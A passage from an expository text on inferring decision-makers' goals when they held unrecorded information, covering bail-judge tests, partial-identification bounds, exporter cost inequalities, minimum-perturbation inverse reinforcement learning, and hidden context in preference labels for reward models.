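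A judge can err by releasing someone who then misses court or by detaining someone who would have come. We scale the losses from the two errors so that they add up to 1, and write $\tau$ for the loss from a needless detention. If the chance of missing court is $p$, the expected loss is $p(1-\tau)$ from release and $(1-p)\tau$ from detention. Release has the lower expected loss when $p$ is below $\tau$, so $\tau$ is also the highest risk that the judge will accept.

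Rambachan then divides the recorded characteristics into two sets. Those in $x_0$, perhaps the defendant's race, may change the judge's threshold. Those in $x_1$, perhaps a history of missed court dates, affect only the judge's estimate of the risk. This is an exclusion restriction like the one in Heckman's model, except that it now concerns what the judge values. Because every released defendant had an estimated risk no higher than $\tau$, every group of released defendants must have an average risk no higher than $\tau$. Every group of detained defendants must have an average risk at least as high. Therefore,

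$$\max_{x_1}\,\mu_1(x_0,x_1)\;\le\;\tau(x_0)\;\le\;\min_{x_1}\,\bar\mu_0(x_0,x_1),$$

where $\mu_1$ is the share of a released group that missed court and $\bar\mu_0$ is the highest share of a detained group that could have done so. Econometricians call conditions of this kind moment inequalities. Rambachan proves that they capture everything the data can show about this question. If some threshold satisfies them for each value of $x_0$, then some private information would reproduce all the judge's decisions. If none does, the decisions contain what Rambachan calls systematic prediction mistakes.

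An example shows how a judge could fail. Suppose that, among defendants of the same race, a strict judge releases some who have missed court before, and 40% of them miss it again. The judge also detains 30% of the defendants with clean records. We can't see what those detainees would have done, but if the court assigns cases at random, more lenient judges see the same mix of people. Suppose the lenient judges release 95% of the defendants with clean records, and 10% of those released miss court. Even if the other 5% would all have missed it too, at most 14.5% of defendants with clean records would miss court if all were released. The strict judge releases 70% of this group, and 10% of those released miss court, which is 7% of the group. The detainees who would have missed court therefore make up at most 7.5% of the group, which is no more than a quarter of those detained.

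This judge would need a threshold of at least 40% to justify the releases and at most 25% to justify the detentions, so no single threshold can justify both. The judge has ranked the two groups wrongly and could do better by releasing some of the detainees with clean records and detaining some of the released people who had missed court before.

This conclusion requires both assumptions. Without the exclusion restriction, the judge could be predicting well but applying odd values, with a threshold of 45% for people with a history of missed court dates and 20% for people with clean records. Without the evidence from lenient judges, the detainees with clean records might all have been planning to flee, and the judge might have known it. Rambachan proves more generally that if every recorded characteristic may affect the judge's values, any pattern of release decisions is consistent with accurate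 beliefs, as long as detained defendants could have been at least as risky as released ones with the same characteristics. If the missing outcomes could take any value, any pattern is consistent with accurate beliefs even under the exclusion restriction.

### Twenty-five judges in New York

New York City suits the test because it asks judges to consider only the risk that a defendant will fail to appear, and because it assigns judges to cases almost at random within each courtroom and shift. Rambachan used arrests from November 2008 to November 2013 and tested the 25 busiest judges, who together heard 243,118 cases and released about 74% of the defendants.

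The recorded characteristics were too detailed to compare defendants by, since they divided them into 134,062 types with about four cases each. Rambachan therefore trained a model on defendants whom other judges had released, and used it to sort each judge's defendants into ten bands of predicted risk. Rambachan used the most lenient fifth of judges to set upper limits on how often detained defendants could have missed court. A judge failed the test if released defendants from one of the five riskier bands missed court more often than the upper limit for detained defendants from one of the five safer bands.

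| What may affect the judge's threshold | Judges failing, out of 25 | Failing after correction for multiple tests |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12 | 6 |
| Race | 12 | 6 |
| Race and age | 12 | 5 |
| Race and whether the charge is a felony | 14 | 8 |

The correction keeps the chance of wrongly failing even one judge at 5%. Five of the 25 judges failed, which is the basis for the study's main finding that at least 20% of New York's judges make systematic prediction mistakes. Strictly, the figure describes only the 25 busiest judges, whose defendants had shorter criminal records than average. It is a minimum because the method detects only mistakes large enough to show up as misrankings between these broad bands.

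More judges fail in the last row, although judges with more flexible goals should be easier to excuse. This is probably because Rambachan sorted defendants into risk bands separately within each combination of race and charge, so the rows are based on different groups.

The judges who failed seem to have reacted too little to the record. Where the data were informative, they acted as if the difference in risk between the safest and riskiest tenths of defendants was smaller than it was. Each judge's largest misranking involved people in the two safest or two riskiest bands, and most of these involved Black defendants.

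Kleinberg and colleagues' earlier and better-known 2018 study compared judges in the same courts with an algorithm. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report its estimate that following the algorithm could reduce crime, measured mainly as failure to appear, by up to 24.7%, or jailing by up to 41.9%. Rambachan points out that treating this comparison as evidence of mistakes requires assuming that all the judges have the same goals and equally good private information, and that their goals do not vary with the defendant's characteristics. The newer test needs none of these assumptions and still finds mistakes, though in fewer decisions.

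### Objections to the exclusion restriction

A judge who fails the test may be predicting badly or may care about something that the exclusion restriction left out. Rambachan says researchers can defend the restriction by following common practice in the field, appealing to legal or social rules about what judges should consider, or checking whether the result holds under several different restrictions.

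The legal argument can show whether a decision was proper, but it doesn't help a learner infer what the judge values, because a judge may knowingly accept a higher risk for a defendant who would lose a job in jail. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call this the omitted payoff problem. They cite Stevenson and Doleac's study of sentencing in Virginia, where a defendant's age, employment, marital status and race all predicted whether judges departed from an algorithm's advice. Sentencing judges may legitimately weigh more than risk, so the study is only indirect evidence about bail in New York, but it suggests that a list containing race, age and felony status is incomplete.

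The seriousness of the charge is the most plausible omission. Kleinberg and colleagues found that judges were most likely to release risky defendants when the current charge was minor, and that they treated safe defendants as risky when it was serious. Judges may pay too much attention to the current charge, or they may think it worse to let someone accused of a serious crime escape. Eight judges still failed the version of Rambachan's test that allowed for the second explanation by giving felonies their own threshold. That counts against the simplest form of that explanation, but a judge could also have different thresholds for different felonies, such as burglary and assault.

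The test also assumes that the judge knew everything on the record. A judge who never read the list of missed court dates could use the rest of the file as well as possible and still fail the test. Rambachan suggests that the weak reaction to risk might reflect some form of inattention. If so, a learner who assumed the judge was fully informed would make the same error as the economist who thought that teenagers knew how returns vary with ability.

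The best way to correct a judge's mistakes depends partly on what the judge knows that isn't in the record. Rambachan simulated replacing judges who made mistakes with an algorithm, but only for the safest and riskiest defendants, where the mistakes occurred. In the worst case consistent with the missing outcomes, this was never worse than the judges' own decisions and was up to 20% better. Replacing the judges for all defendants was up to 25% worse than their own decisions for some ways of weighing missed court dates against detentions, possibly because the judges had useful unrecorded information about defendants of intermediate risk.

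*Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (2026) proves that decisions and their visible outcomes are a poor guide to whether the judge or the algorithm was better informed. If two agents decide simultaneously, a test can identify the better informed one, but only by giving the decision-maker an incentive to choose badly. If they decide one after the other, no test can identify which is better informed. The results improve when the agents must also forecast the consequences of the actions taken.

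### What a learner can still predict

In *Counterfactuals with Latent Information*, Bergemann, Brooks and Morris (2022) study the reverse case, where the learner knows the rewards and has data on behaviour but doesn't know what information people had. The learner predicts what would happen if the rewards changed and the information stayed the same, without trying to recover that information.

One of their examples concerns workers deciding whether to take a job. Half the workers would gain 1 from it and half would lose 1. In the data, half of them take the job, and three-quarters of all workers make the choice that turns out to be right for them. Suppose the government now offers 0.4 to anyone who takes the job. The table shows what happens under two accounts of the workers' information, both of which fit the original data perfectly:

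| What workers know | Take the job without the subsidy | Take it with the subsidy | Average payoff with the subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half know their outcome and half know nothing | 50% | 75% | 0.55 |
| Everyone has a hint that is right 75% of the time | 50% | 50% | 0.45 |

In the first row, the uninformed workers see the job as an even bet, so a small subsidy persuades all of them. In the second, a worker with a discouraging hint expects to lose 0.5, and a subsidy of 0.4 isn't enough to compensate. Bergemann and colleagues prove that these two accounts give the highest and lowest possible average payoffs, so the learner can predict an average between 0.45 and 0.55.

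To find such limits in general, they imagine that each person makes the old and the new decision simultaneously, using the same information. Let $P(a,\hat a,u)$ be the probability that a person takes action $a$ in the old problem and $\hat a$ in the new one when the unknown fact is $u$. These probabilities must match the data on $a$ and $u$. They must also leave nobody with a reason to switch, so for every pair $a,\hat a$ and every alternative $a'$,

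$$\sum_u \left[r(a,u)-r(a',u)\right]P(a,\hat a,u) \ge 0,$$

and the same must hold for $\hat a$ with the new rewards. All these conditions are linear, so a standard optimisation program can find the highest and lowest payoffs that satisfy them. The learner never has to describe the information itself, which could take infinitely many forms.

How precisely the learner can predict depends on the data. If every worker had chosen correctly, they must all have been fully informed, and the prediction would be exact. It would also be exact if workers had been right only half the time, because then they must have known nothing. The prediction is less precise with selective labels, where the data show how the job turned out only for those who took it. The upper limit in the example then rises from 0.55 to 0.65, because the workers who declined may have been giving up more than the learner can see.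 Selective labels make no difference to the prediction for a pay cut, because anyone who declined the job at the old wage would also decline it at a lower one.

The assumption that information stays the same matters more. If the subsidy came with career advice, or if workers had more reason to investigate the job, their information could change. If it can change in any way, the range in the example widens to between 0.4 and 0.7. Bergemann and colleagues regard fixed information as a natural starting point that deserves scepticism in some applications.

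More varied data can reveal the beliefs themselves. If the government offered randomly chosen subsidies, a worker who would accept 0.4 but nothing lower must think the chance of gaining from the job is 30%, which makes the expected loss exactly 0.4. The share of workers who accept each subsidy would reveal the whole distribution of beliefs. But this calculation requires knowing that the job is worth 1 or −1. Otherwise, a worker holding out for a larger subsidy might be more pessimistic about the job or might dislike it more when it goes badly.

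Separating goals from information requires something that shifts one and not the other. *Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models* (2026) studies people who find it costly to pay attention, and assumes that the value of each option and the cost of attention depend on different recorded variables. In its benchmark case, where tastes have no unrecorded component, an analyst can recover the cost of attention and the value of one option even if people's beliefs are wrong and the analyst doesn't know them. Without knowing those beliefs, the analyst can learn only some features of the other option's value.

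An, Hu and Xiao (2018) obtain a more optimistic result for decisions that people make repeatedly over time. They show that, in a dynamic discrete choice model, choice probabilities can identify both people's preferences and their expectations about how their circumstances will change, without assuming that those expectations are correct. They apply the method to women's decisions about whether to work. This does not contradict Manski, because their model relies on added structure instead of an assumption about beliefs. Their result also concerns expectations about the future, whereas the doctors knew a fact about their current patient that the learner did not.

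## What can be concluded without knowing what the demonstrator knew

A learner that doesn't know what information the demonstrator had can still rule out some goals. It can work out the answer under every possible assumption about what the demonstrator knew, instead of picking one assumption. Economists call this partial identification, and researchers in imitation learning use the same idea to limit how badly a copied policy can perform. The resulting range of answers may be narrow enough to use or so wide that it rules out almost nothing.

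### Worst-case bounds

Manski developed the simplest version around 1990. Take the chatbot whose users rated 450 of 2,000 answers and gave 240 thumbs-up. If users liked none of the 1,550 unrated answers, they liked 12% of the total. If they liked all of them, the figure is 89.5%. The true share, which was 65% in that example, has to lie somewhere between. Let $y$ be 1 if the user likes the answer and $R$ be 1 if the user rates it. Then

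$$P(y=1,R=1) \;\le\; P(y=1) \;\le\; P(y=1,R=1) + P(R=0).$$

These worst-case bounds require no assumption about who responds. The gap between them equals the share of answers without a rating, here 77.5 percentage points, and adding more users doesn't narrow it if the response rate stays the same. The method works only if the missing quantity has a lowest and a highest possible value, which is true of a share but usually not of the reward a person attaches to an outcome.

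An experiment can narrow the range. Suppose the app asks a random half of its users "Did you love this answer?" and the other half "Was anything wrong?" In the first group, 40% press thumbs-up and 5% thumbs-down, so the share who liked the answer is between 40% and 95%. In the second, 10% press thumbs-up and 30% thumbs-down, so the share is between 10% and 70%. If the wording affects only who responds, both groups like the answers equally, and the true share is between 40% and 70%. Heckman's correction would give a single number, but only by assuming a curve.

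The bounds are less informative for the clinic where nurses entered only some blood-pressure readings. That database fitted equally well with doctors giving A to 90% of patients with low pressure or to 64%, and many other rates fit too. It contains 800 low readings, 720 of them from patients on A, and has no reading for 450 patients on A and 2,450 on B. If every unrecorded patient on B had low pressure and no unrecorded patient on A did, doctors gave A to only 22% of low-pressure patients (720 of 3,250). The opposite case gives 94% (1,170 of 1,250). Under the softmax rule with a temperature of 1, A's inferred advantage for these patients could be anywhere from −1.3 to 2.7, so the learner can't tell which drug the doctors prefer for low blood pressure.

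A fairly weak assumption is enough to show that A's inferred advantage is positive. Suppose the learner is confident that, among patients on the same drug, nurses are at least as likely to enter a low reading as a high one. Low pressure is then no more common among the unrecorded patients on each drug than among the recorded ones, so at most 560 of the 2,450 unrecorded patients on B and 432 of the 450 on A can have it. The share of low-pressure patients who received A must therefore be between 53% and 94%. This puts A's inferred advantage between 0.1 and 2.7, so its size is still very uncertain.

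### Firms that knew at least three things

In that example, the learner knew which fact was missing. Often, though, a learner can name only a few things that the demonstrator must have known. *What Do Exporters Know?* (Dickstein and Morales, 2018) shows how much a learner can infer from such a partial list.

Dickstein and Morales studied 266 Chilean chemical firms between 1995 and 2005, using customs records and an industrial survey. Each year, a firm decided whether to sell in each of 22 countries. Selling in a country involves a fixed cost, which doesn't depend on how much the firm sells. The firm exports there if the profit it expects before paying this cost is at least as large as the cost. Dickstein and Morales wanted to infer the cost from the firms' decisions, but the records don't include the profit the firms expected.

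The records also don't show what a firm that stayed out would have earned. Dickstein and Morales estimated this from the firm's domestic sales and from how exporters' sales in that country compared with their sales at home. They assumed that gross profit is a fifth of revenue and that a firm doesn't know in advance whether it will do unusually well in a particular country compared with other Chilean firms. They relaxed the second assumption in an extension. Without this estimate, they would have faced the same selective labels problem as researchers who study bail.

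Researchers commonly assume that firms foresaw their revenue exactly. If firms didn't, their decisions follow actual revenue only loosely, and a learner that assumes perfect foresight underestimates how much revenue mattered relative to costs, so it overestimates the costs. For example, suppose the average firm would earn a gross profit of \$20,000 in a market, the average fixed cost is \$100,000, and firms foresee half of the variation in profit. If forecasts, forecast errors and differences in cost are all normally distributed, the learner doubles the \$80,000 gap between average cost and average profit, and estimates the average cost at \$180,000.

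### What the inequalities say

Dickstein and Morales avoid specifying the forecasts by using two kinds of moment inequalities, which are limits on averages that must hold if the firms acted sensibly.

The revealed-preference inequality is easiest to see if every firm faces the same fixed cost, $f$. A firm that exported must have expected a gross profit of at least $f$, so the average forecast among exporters is at least $f$. Nobody recorded the forecasts, but if firms have rational expectations, their forecast errors average zero in any group defined by facts the firms knew when they decided, including the decision itself. So the exporters' average *actual* profit is also at least $f$, and the average profit the other firms would have earned by exporting is at most $f$. If those averages are \$120,000 and \$70,000, the cost lies between them.

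The learner can narrow the range by repeating this comparison among, say, large firms considering nearby countries, because firms know their own size and the distance. It can't do this with facts the firms didn't know. For example, among firms that entered a market just before a recession nobody foresaw, the average profit may be well below $f$ even though every decision was sensible. So the learner needs a list of things the firms knew. The list doesn't have to be complete, because whatever else a firm knew has already influenced its choice, and the argument never uses the forecast itself.

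Real costs differ between firms, and exporters tend to be the ones with low costs. Their average profit can therefore be below the average cost. Let $f$ now be the average cost, let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the differences around it, and let $y$ be a firm's actual gross profit, or an estimate of it for a firm that stayed out. Let $d$ be 1 if the firm exported and 0 if it did not, and let $Z$ be the facts that firms certainly knew. The corrected condition is

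$$E\left[d\,(y-f) + (1-d)\,\sigma\,\frac{\phi(x)}{1-\Phi(x)}\,\middle|\,Z\right] \ge 0, \qquad x = \frac{y-f}{\sigma}.$$

The second term is a mirror image of Heckman's inverse Mills ratio and gives the average excess cost of the firms that stayed out. Differences in cost average zero over all firms, so this excess exactly offsets the exporters' savings. The ratio should use forecast profit, but using actual profit instead can only raise its expected value, because the ratio's graph curves upward and actual profit is a noisier number with the same average (Jensen's inequality). The condition therefore still holds at the true cost. It sets an upper limit on $f$, and a matching condition sets a lower one.

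Dickstein and Morales introduced the odds-based inequality, which compares the number of firms that exported with the number that the assumed cost implies. Suppose that 100 firms all expect a profit equal to the average cost, and that their costs vary so that exporting follows the two-option softmax rule with a temperature of 1. Half of them export. If the learner saw the forecasts, it could weight each of the 50 firms that stayed out by its odds of exporting, which are 1 to 1, and get 50, the number of exporters. Suppose it sees actual profits instead, and these are one unit above the forecast for half the firms and one unit below for the rest. The odds it calculates are 2.72 for the first half and 0.37 for the second. They average 1.54, so the weighted total is 77.

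The total is too high, but the learner knows that noise can only push it up. In general,

$$E\left[(1-d)\,\frac{\Phi(x)}{1-\Phi(x)} - d\,\middle|\,Z\right] \ge 0,$$

where normal costs replace the softmax rule. In the example, if the learner assumes a higher cost, the weighted total falls, and it reaches 50 when the assumed cost is 0.43 units too high. The learner can therefore rule out anything higher. Weighting the exporters by their odds of staying out rules out any cost more than 0.43 units too low. If the firms had foreseen their profits perfectly, the two limits would meet.

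Both kinds of inequality let the learner drop its assumptions about information, but it must still assume a shape for the differences in cost. Using both kinds together gives a much narrower range of estimates. In the chemicals data, the extra cost of exporting 10,000 km further was between \$101,000 and \$293,000 using only the odds-based inequalities, between \$110,000 and \$333,000 using only revealed preference, and between \$143,000 and \$194,000 using both.

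### What the exporters study found

The list of things that firms certainly knew consisted of the distance to the country, Chile's total exports to it in the firm's sector in the previous year, and the firm's domestic sales in the previous year. The table shows the average fixed cost of exporting chemicals under three assumptions, in thousands of dollars at 2000 prices.

| What firms knew | Argentina | Japan | United States |
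|---|---|---|---|
| Their revenue exactly | 868 | 2,621 | 1,645 |
| Those three facts and nothing else | 349 | 1,069 | 668 |
| At least those three facts | 80 to 103 | 309 to 414 | 181 to 240 |

The last row gives 95% confidence sets, which allow for sampling error. For Argentina, the cost is about a tenth of the perfect-foresight estimate. The decisions are the same in every row, so a government that used the first row to design an export subsidy could greatly overestimate the cost that keeps firms from exporting.

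In the second row, firms are assumed to have known only three facts, and in the third, at least those three. If firms had known only those three, both assumptions would hold, and the second row should lie within the third row's ranges, apart from sampling error. It lies outside them, which suggests that firms knew more, or that some other part of the model is wrong.

The ranges are less certain than they look. Dickstein and Morales's 2015 draft estimated the cost of entering Argentina at \$894,000 under perfect foresight, \$594,000 with a fully specified information set, and \$270,000 to \$298,000 under the inequalities. The order is the same as in the published version, but the last range is about three times as high and does not overlap the published one. The draft estimated firms' potential revenue differently, which may explain some of the change. A confidence set from moment inequalities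 allows for many possibilities about what firms knew, but it still assumes the rest of the model is correct. If gross profit were not a fifth of revenue, the published dollar figures would all change, though the ratios between the rows would stay the same.

The inequalities can also test what firms knew. If firms knew some fact, the inequalities must hold within groups defined by it. If no cost satisfies them all, either the firms didn't know the fact or the model is wrong in another way. Dickstein and Morales rejected perfect foresight for both chemical and food exporters, but could not reject the three-fact list for either. When they added a measure of how well Chilean firms had sold in each country the year before, they could not reject that large firms knew it, even large firms that had not exported to the country. They did reject this for most groups of small firms. Failing to reject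 is weak evidence of knowledge, particularly in chemicals, where the three-fact list had a p-value of 0.11. The contrast between large and small firms is more convincing because it comes from testing the same fact with the same model.

Reynaert, Xu and Zhao (2025), in *Estimating Choice Models with Unobserved Expectations over Attributes*, reanalysed the chemical firms with a method that assumes the learner can list everything any firm might have used. They allowed for four types of firm, all of which knew the three facts. They estimated that 15% used only those facts, 56% also used the number of Chilean firms already exporting to the country, and 29% used the facts, that number and the previous year's sales measure. Their cost estimates overlapped with the ranges from the inequalities. The overlap is reassuring about the treatment of information, but the two studies share the data, the export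 model and the assumption about profit margins.

Reynaert and colleagues also looked at European car buyers, where the effect on the inferred goal was large. An earlier study had assumed that buyers knew their future fuel costs and found that they valued a euro of those costs at 91 cents, almost as much as a euro of present costs. When Reynaert and colleagues allowed for some buyers predicting the costs from fuel efficiency alone and others from fuel prices alone, the estimate fell to 23 cents.

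### When even a partial list is too much to assume

Gualdani and Sinha (2020), in *Identification and Inference in Discrete Choice Models with Imperfect Information*, place no restriction on what people learn before they choose. They do assume that people start with common prior beliefs, which may depend on their characteristics, and that people update these beliefs correctly and pick the option with the highest expected reward.

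For each candidate reward function, the learner tests whether the demonstrator could have had some information that would have led to the recorded choices. It can do this with the same kind of linear conditions that Bergemann and colleagues used for known rewards, except that the conditions must now fit the recorded choices and the prior beliefs.

At the original clinic, where a quarter of patients have low blood pressure and a quarter receive A, this procedure rules out almost nothing. Fully informed doctors would prescribe that way whatever the ratio $k$ between A's value to a low-pressure patient and B's value to a high-pressure one. Now suppose that 60% of patients receive A. Even if every low-pressure patient is in that group, the rest of the group are high-pressure patients, who make up 35% of all patients. Prescribing A to the whole group makes sense only if $0.25k$ is at least 0.35,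 so $k$ must be at least 1.4. Any larger value fits as well. The learner can find this lower limit without data on what the doctors measured, but it does need the share of patients who have low pressure.

Gualdani and Sinha applied the method to the 2017 British general election. They assumed that voters knew how far each party was from their own views on a few prominent issues, but might be unsure about the candidates and less publicised policies. Several conclusions about voters' preferences held when the analysis assumed that everyone was fully informed about these matters, or that nobody knew anything beyond their prior beliefs, but were no longer clear-cut when it allowed for any level of information. When they simulated an election with fully informed voters, fewer people abstained, and the Conservative and Labour parties both lost vote share. A learner can therefore draw some conclusions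 about how more information would change people's choices, even if it can't determine their preferences.

### How much information would have to be missing?

The methods so far look for goals that fit the choices. In their method, minimum-perturbation IRL, Benac and colleagues instead assume that the demonstrators acted nearly optimally and ask how much missing information it would take to make the recorded choices look that way. They want to give analysts a number for judging how cautiously to treat a dataset, for instance before using it to evaluate a new treatment policy. They don't try to recover the missing facts.

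Suppose the records contain $N$ trajectories, such as stays in intensive care. Each trajectory $n$ gets its own set of numbers, $z_n$, which stands in for whatever the demonstrator knew about that case and the database lacks. The aim is to make these numbers as small as possible while still explaining the actions:

$$\min_{z,\,r}\;\sum_n \|z_n\| \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{n,t} \text{mismatch}\left(a_{nt},\,\pi_r(x_{nt},z_n)\right) \le \zeta.$$

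Here $x_{nt}$ is the recorded situation at time $t$, $a_{nt}$ is the action taken, $\pi_r$ is the best policy for reward $r$, and $\zeta$ is the amount of mismatch the learner allows. If every $z_n$ is zero, this is ordinary IRL.

The size of $z_n$ means nothing unless something fixes its units. If the reward contained a term such as $\theta z_n$, the learner could make $z_n$ as small as it liked by making $\theta$ large. Benac and colleagues avoid this by adding $z_n$ to the reward through bumps of fixed height:

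$$r(x,a,z_n) = \bar r(x,a) + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \kappa(x,\mu_k)\,z_{n,k,a}.$$

The shared reward, $\bar r$, is the same in every trajectory. Each $\kappa$ is a bell-shaped function that equals 1 at its centre, $\mu_k$, and decreases for less similar situations. If $z_{n,k,a}$ is 2, action $a$ was worth 2 more than usual in situations like $\mu_k$ in trajectory $n$. The size of a perturbation is the sum of the absolute values of its $z_{n,k,a}$. The learner counts this size once per trajectory, so one hidden fact that affects twenty decisions isn't counted twenty times.

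Training has two phases. In the first, the learner sets every $z_n$ to zero and runs ordinary IRL, so that the shared reward explains as much as it can from the record. In the second, it freezes the shared reward and fits the perturbations, the centres of the bumps and the $Q$ values, by minimising a sum of four parts:

$$-\sum_{n,t} \log \pi(a_{nt}|x_{nt},z_n) + \lambda\,(\text{Bellman error}) + \alpha\,(\text{size of } z) + \beta\,(\text{drift}).$$

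The first part encourages the learner to match the actions. The Bellman error measures how far the $Q$ values are from the ones that the rewards imply, and including it stops the learner from simply copying behaviour. The third part keeps the perturbations small and few. "Drift" is how far the $Q$ values with no perturbation have moved since the first phase. Without this penalty, the learner could improve the match by changing these values, and the perturbations would come out too small.

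### Results in simulations and intensive care

Benac and colleagues tested the method on three navigation tasks, a simulator of chemotherapy for a slow-growing brain tumour, and the intensive-care records of treatment for low blood pressure. For the navigation tasks, the table includes only actions at the forks, where the hidden signal matters.

| Data | What is hidden or recorded | Actions matched by standard IRL | Actions matched with perturbations | Average size |
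|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | One fork, one hidden signal | 67.9% | 99.6% | 1.2 |
| Navigation | Two forks, one hidden signal | 59.6% | 98.4% | 1.1 |
| Navigation | Two forks, two hidden signals | 59.4% | 97.1% | 2.7 |
| Chemotherapy | All but one tissue measure recorded | 93.7% | 97.7% | 0.54 |
| Chemotherapy | Two tissue measures and time recorded | 91.7% | 97.2% | 0.91 |
| Chemotherapy | Only time recorded | 87.9% | 96.3% | 1.65 |
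| Intensive care | All 14 clinical variables and time | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.63 |
| Intensive care | Time and weak predictors | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.56 |
| Intensive care | Only time | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.66 |

The clearest results come from navigation, where adding a second fork didn't increase the perturbation when the same signal governed both forks, but adding a second signal more than doubled it. The perturbations were concentrated near the forks, which showed where the hidden information mattered. They also showed which trajectories shared that information, separating them into two groups when there was one signal and four when there were two.

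The simulated chemotherapy patients need a decision each month for 30 months. When the learner saw only the month, standard IRL did worst around months 3, 9 and 22, and the largest perturbations appeared near those months. In the intensive care data, adding variables that barely predict treatment left the perturbation almost unchanged, while adding the rest cut it by more than half. The size of the perturbation seems to depend on missing information that matters for the decision, not on the number of variables in the database.

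The rise from 63% to 89% in intensive care is less impressive than it sounds, because the learner fits each stay's perturbation to the same actions it is scored on. The 89% therefore doesn't measure how well the model predicts new decisions. Each perturbation has 120 adjustable numbers (30 bumps for each of four actions), while the average stay has only about 60 decisions. The penalty pushes many of those numbers towards zero, but Benac and colleagues' comparison with earlier methods, which matched 50 to 60% of actions, is still not like for like if those methods could not adjust to each stay.

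Sizes from different datasets aren't comparable either, because they depend on the temperature, the number and width of the bumps, and the weight of the penalty. Benac and colleagues hold the temperature at 0.3 for this reason. They also warn that the bumps become hard to fit when the record has many variables.

### What if the experts were wrong?

The method assumes the demonstrators were close to optimal, and Benac and colleagues present no experiment with demonstrators who make mistakes. They also don't report the size of the perturbation the method gives when nothing is hidden. So we don't know how large it would be for a complete record of ordinary human behaviour.

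In the original clinic, standard IRL gives B a lead of $\ln 3$. With a temperature of 1, raising the predicted chance of the drug each patient received to 90% takes a perturbation of about 3.3 for a patient on A and 1.1 for a patient on B. These sizes are calculated only from the prescriptions, so they are the same whether the prescriptions resulted from a hidden reading, mistakes or differing goals. They also don't depend on how much A is worth to the patients who need it, so a small perturbation doesn't mean that the missing information is unimportant. The second phase freezes the shared reward, so B keeps its misleading lead.

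Differing goals are particularly hard to exclude because a perturbation is a change in the reward for one trajectory. A doctor who dislikes giving fluids would produce a perturbation against fluids for each patient, and so would a doctor who had noticed a sign of heart failure in each patient. A perturbation can also fit a consistent mistake as easily as a consistent reason. Erratic mistakes are harder to fit, because a smooth perturbation can't favour two different actions in nearly identical situations. But time is part of the recorded situation, so the learner can still treat two similar hours as different.

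A sufficiently large perturbation can explain almost any behaviour. Benac and colleagues note that, at the extreme, $z_n$ could encode the whole sequence of actions. The method can therefore never show that the experts were wrong, whereas Rambachan's test could show this for some bail judges because it used what happened to defendants.

Differences between perturbation sizes are easier to interpret than the sizes themselves. Removing the clinical variables from the intensive-care record raised the size from 5.6 to 13.7. The clinicians, their goals and their mistakes were the same in both runs, so the increase of about 8 is good evidence of what those variables contribute. If the sizes are roughly additive, unrecorded information would have to matter about 70% as much as all the recorded clinical variables together to explain the remaining 5.6 by itself. That seems high for information that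 clinicians saw but never wrote down, so disagreement and error probably explain part of it.

Researchers could check this by running the method on complete records from simulated doctors who make mistakes and measuring how large the perturbations are. With real records, they could withhold the nurses' notes, fit the perturbations, and test whether patients with similar perturbations had similar notes. Mistakes should not produce this pattern unless the doctors erred more often with certain kinds of patient.

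### Omitted-variable sensitivity analysis

Benac and colleagues describe their work as in the spirit of an older statistical practice of calculating how strong a hidden variable would have to be to overturn a conclusion. Suppose patients on a drug leave hospital four days sooner than patients with similar records who don't receive it, but frailty, which isn't recorded, lengthens stays. In a linear regression, the bias from leaving out a variable is its effect on the outcome multiplied by how much it differs between the two groups, after adjusting for the recorded variables. If frailty adds eight days to a stay, it would have to be 50 percentage points less common among patients on the drug to explain the whole difference, and a doctor can judge whether a gap that large is plausible.

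The studies that Benac and colleagues cite make this judgement easier in different ways. In a study of Catholic schools in the United States, Altonji, Elder and Taber (2005) used selection on recorded factors to gauge how much selection to expect on unrecorded ones. Oster (2019) looked at how far an estimate moves when the analyst adds recorded variables, and at how much more of the variation in the outcome those variables explain. Cinelli and Hazlett (2020) summarised an estimate's fragility in a "robustness value". If an estimate is four times its standard error in a regression with 400 degrees of freedom, its robustness value is 18%, which means that a hidden variable explaining 18% of the remaining variation in both treatment and outcome would be just strong enough to reduce the estimate to zero.

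These methods measure how much information could be missing before a conclusion no longer holds. Minimum-perturbation IRL instead assumes that the experts were right and measures how much information must be missing for that to be true. An analyst deciding whether an inferred goal is safe to act on needs to know how much missing information would overturn it, and a perturbation of 5.6 doesn't measure that.

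In the clinic example, the learner inferred that B is the better drug to give everyone, which is true only if $k$ is below 3. In the earlier case where the doctors follow a signal of known accuracy, the highest $k$ that fits their choices determines how much worse giving everyone B could be than giving everyone A. We measure this loss as an average per patient, in units of B's value to a patient with high pressure.

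| Share of "low" readings that are right | Highest $k$ that fits | Largest possible loss from choosing B |
|---|---|---|
| 25% (no information) | 3 | 0 |
| 50% | 5 | 0.5 |
| 60% | 6.5 | 0.9 |
| 90% | 29 | 6.5 |
| 100% | No limit | No limit |

Any useful unrecorded signal makes it possible that A is the better drug for everyone, so the inferred ranking is never certain. But when the doctors knew little more than the record shows, choosing the wrong drug leads to only a small loss. A learner that can tolerate a loss of 0.5 can act on the inferred ranking if it is confident that no more than half of the doctors' "low" readings were right.

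## Comparison labels whose context was not recorded

The doctors at the clinic shared a goal and knew one fact that the record lacked. A dataset of comparisons between a language model's answers usually pools the judgements of many people, who differ in what they know, what they want and how they read their instructions. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects an annotator's judgement but is not an input to the reward model. This may include information the developer has on file. For example, if annotators worked from two different sets of instructions and the reward model doesn't receive the set that applied, the instructions are hidden context.

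The term covers private information, differing goals and ordinary inconsistency. In one of their examples, a company asks customers to rate a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions. Most customers come from well-off families and prefer answers that leave out Pell Grants, which are aid for low-income students. The reward model learns to score such information low, which slightly helps most users and badly hurts those who need the grant. This repeats the clinic's error, since the comparisons show how many people prefer an answer but not how much it matters to them.

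### How a reward model combines conflicting labels

Let $u(a,z)$ be the value of answer $a$ in context $z$. When $z$ is hidden, the learner sees only how often people prefer each answer to each other one:

$$p(a,b) = P_z\left[u(a,z) > u(b,z)\right],$$

with ties counting as half. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove what a Bradley-Terry model does with these numbers in an ideal case, where the learner has unlimited data, sees every pair equally often and can give each answer any score it likes. Setting the slope of the training loss to zero gives, for every answer $a$,

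$$\sum_{b \ne a} \frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-[r(a)-r(b)]\right)} = \sum_{b \ne a} p(a,b).$$

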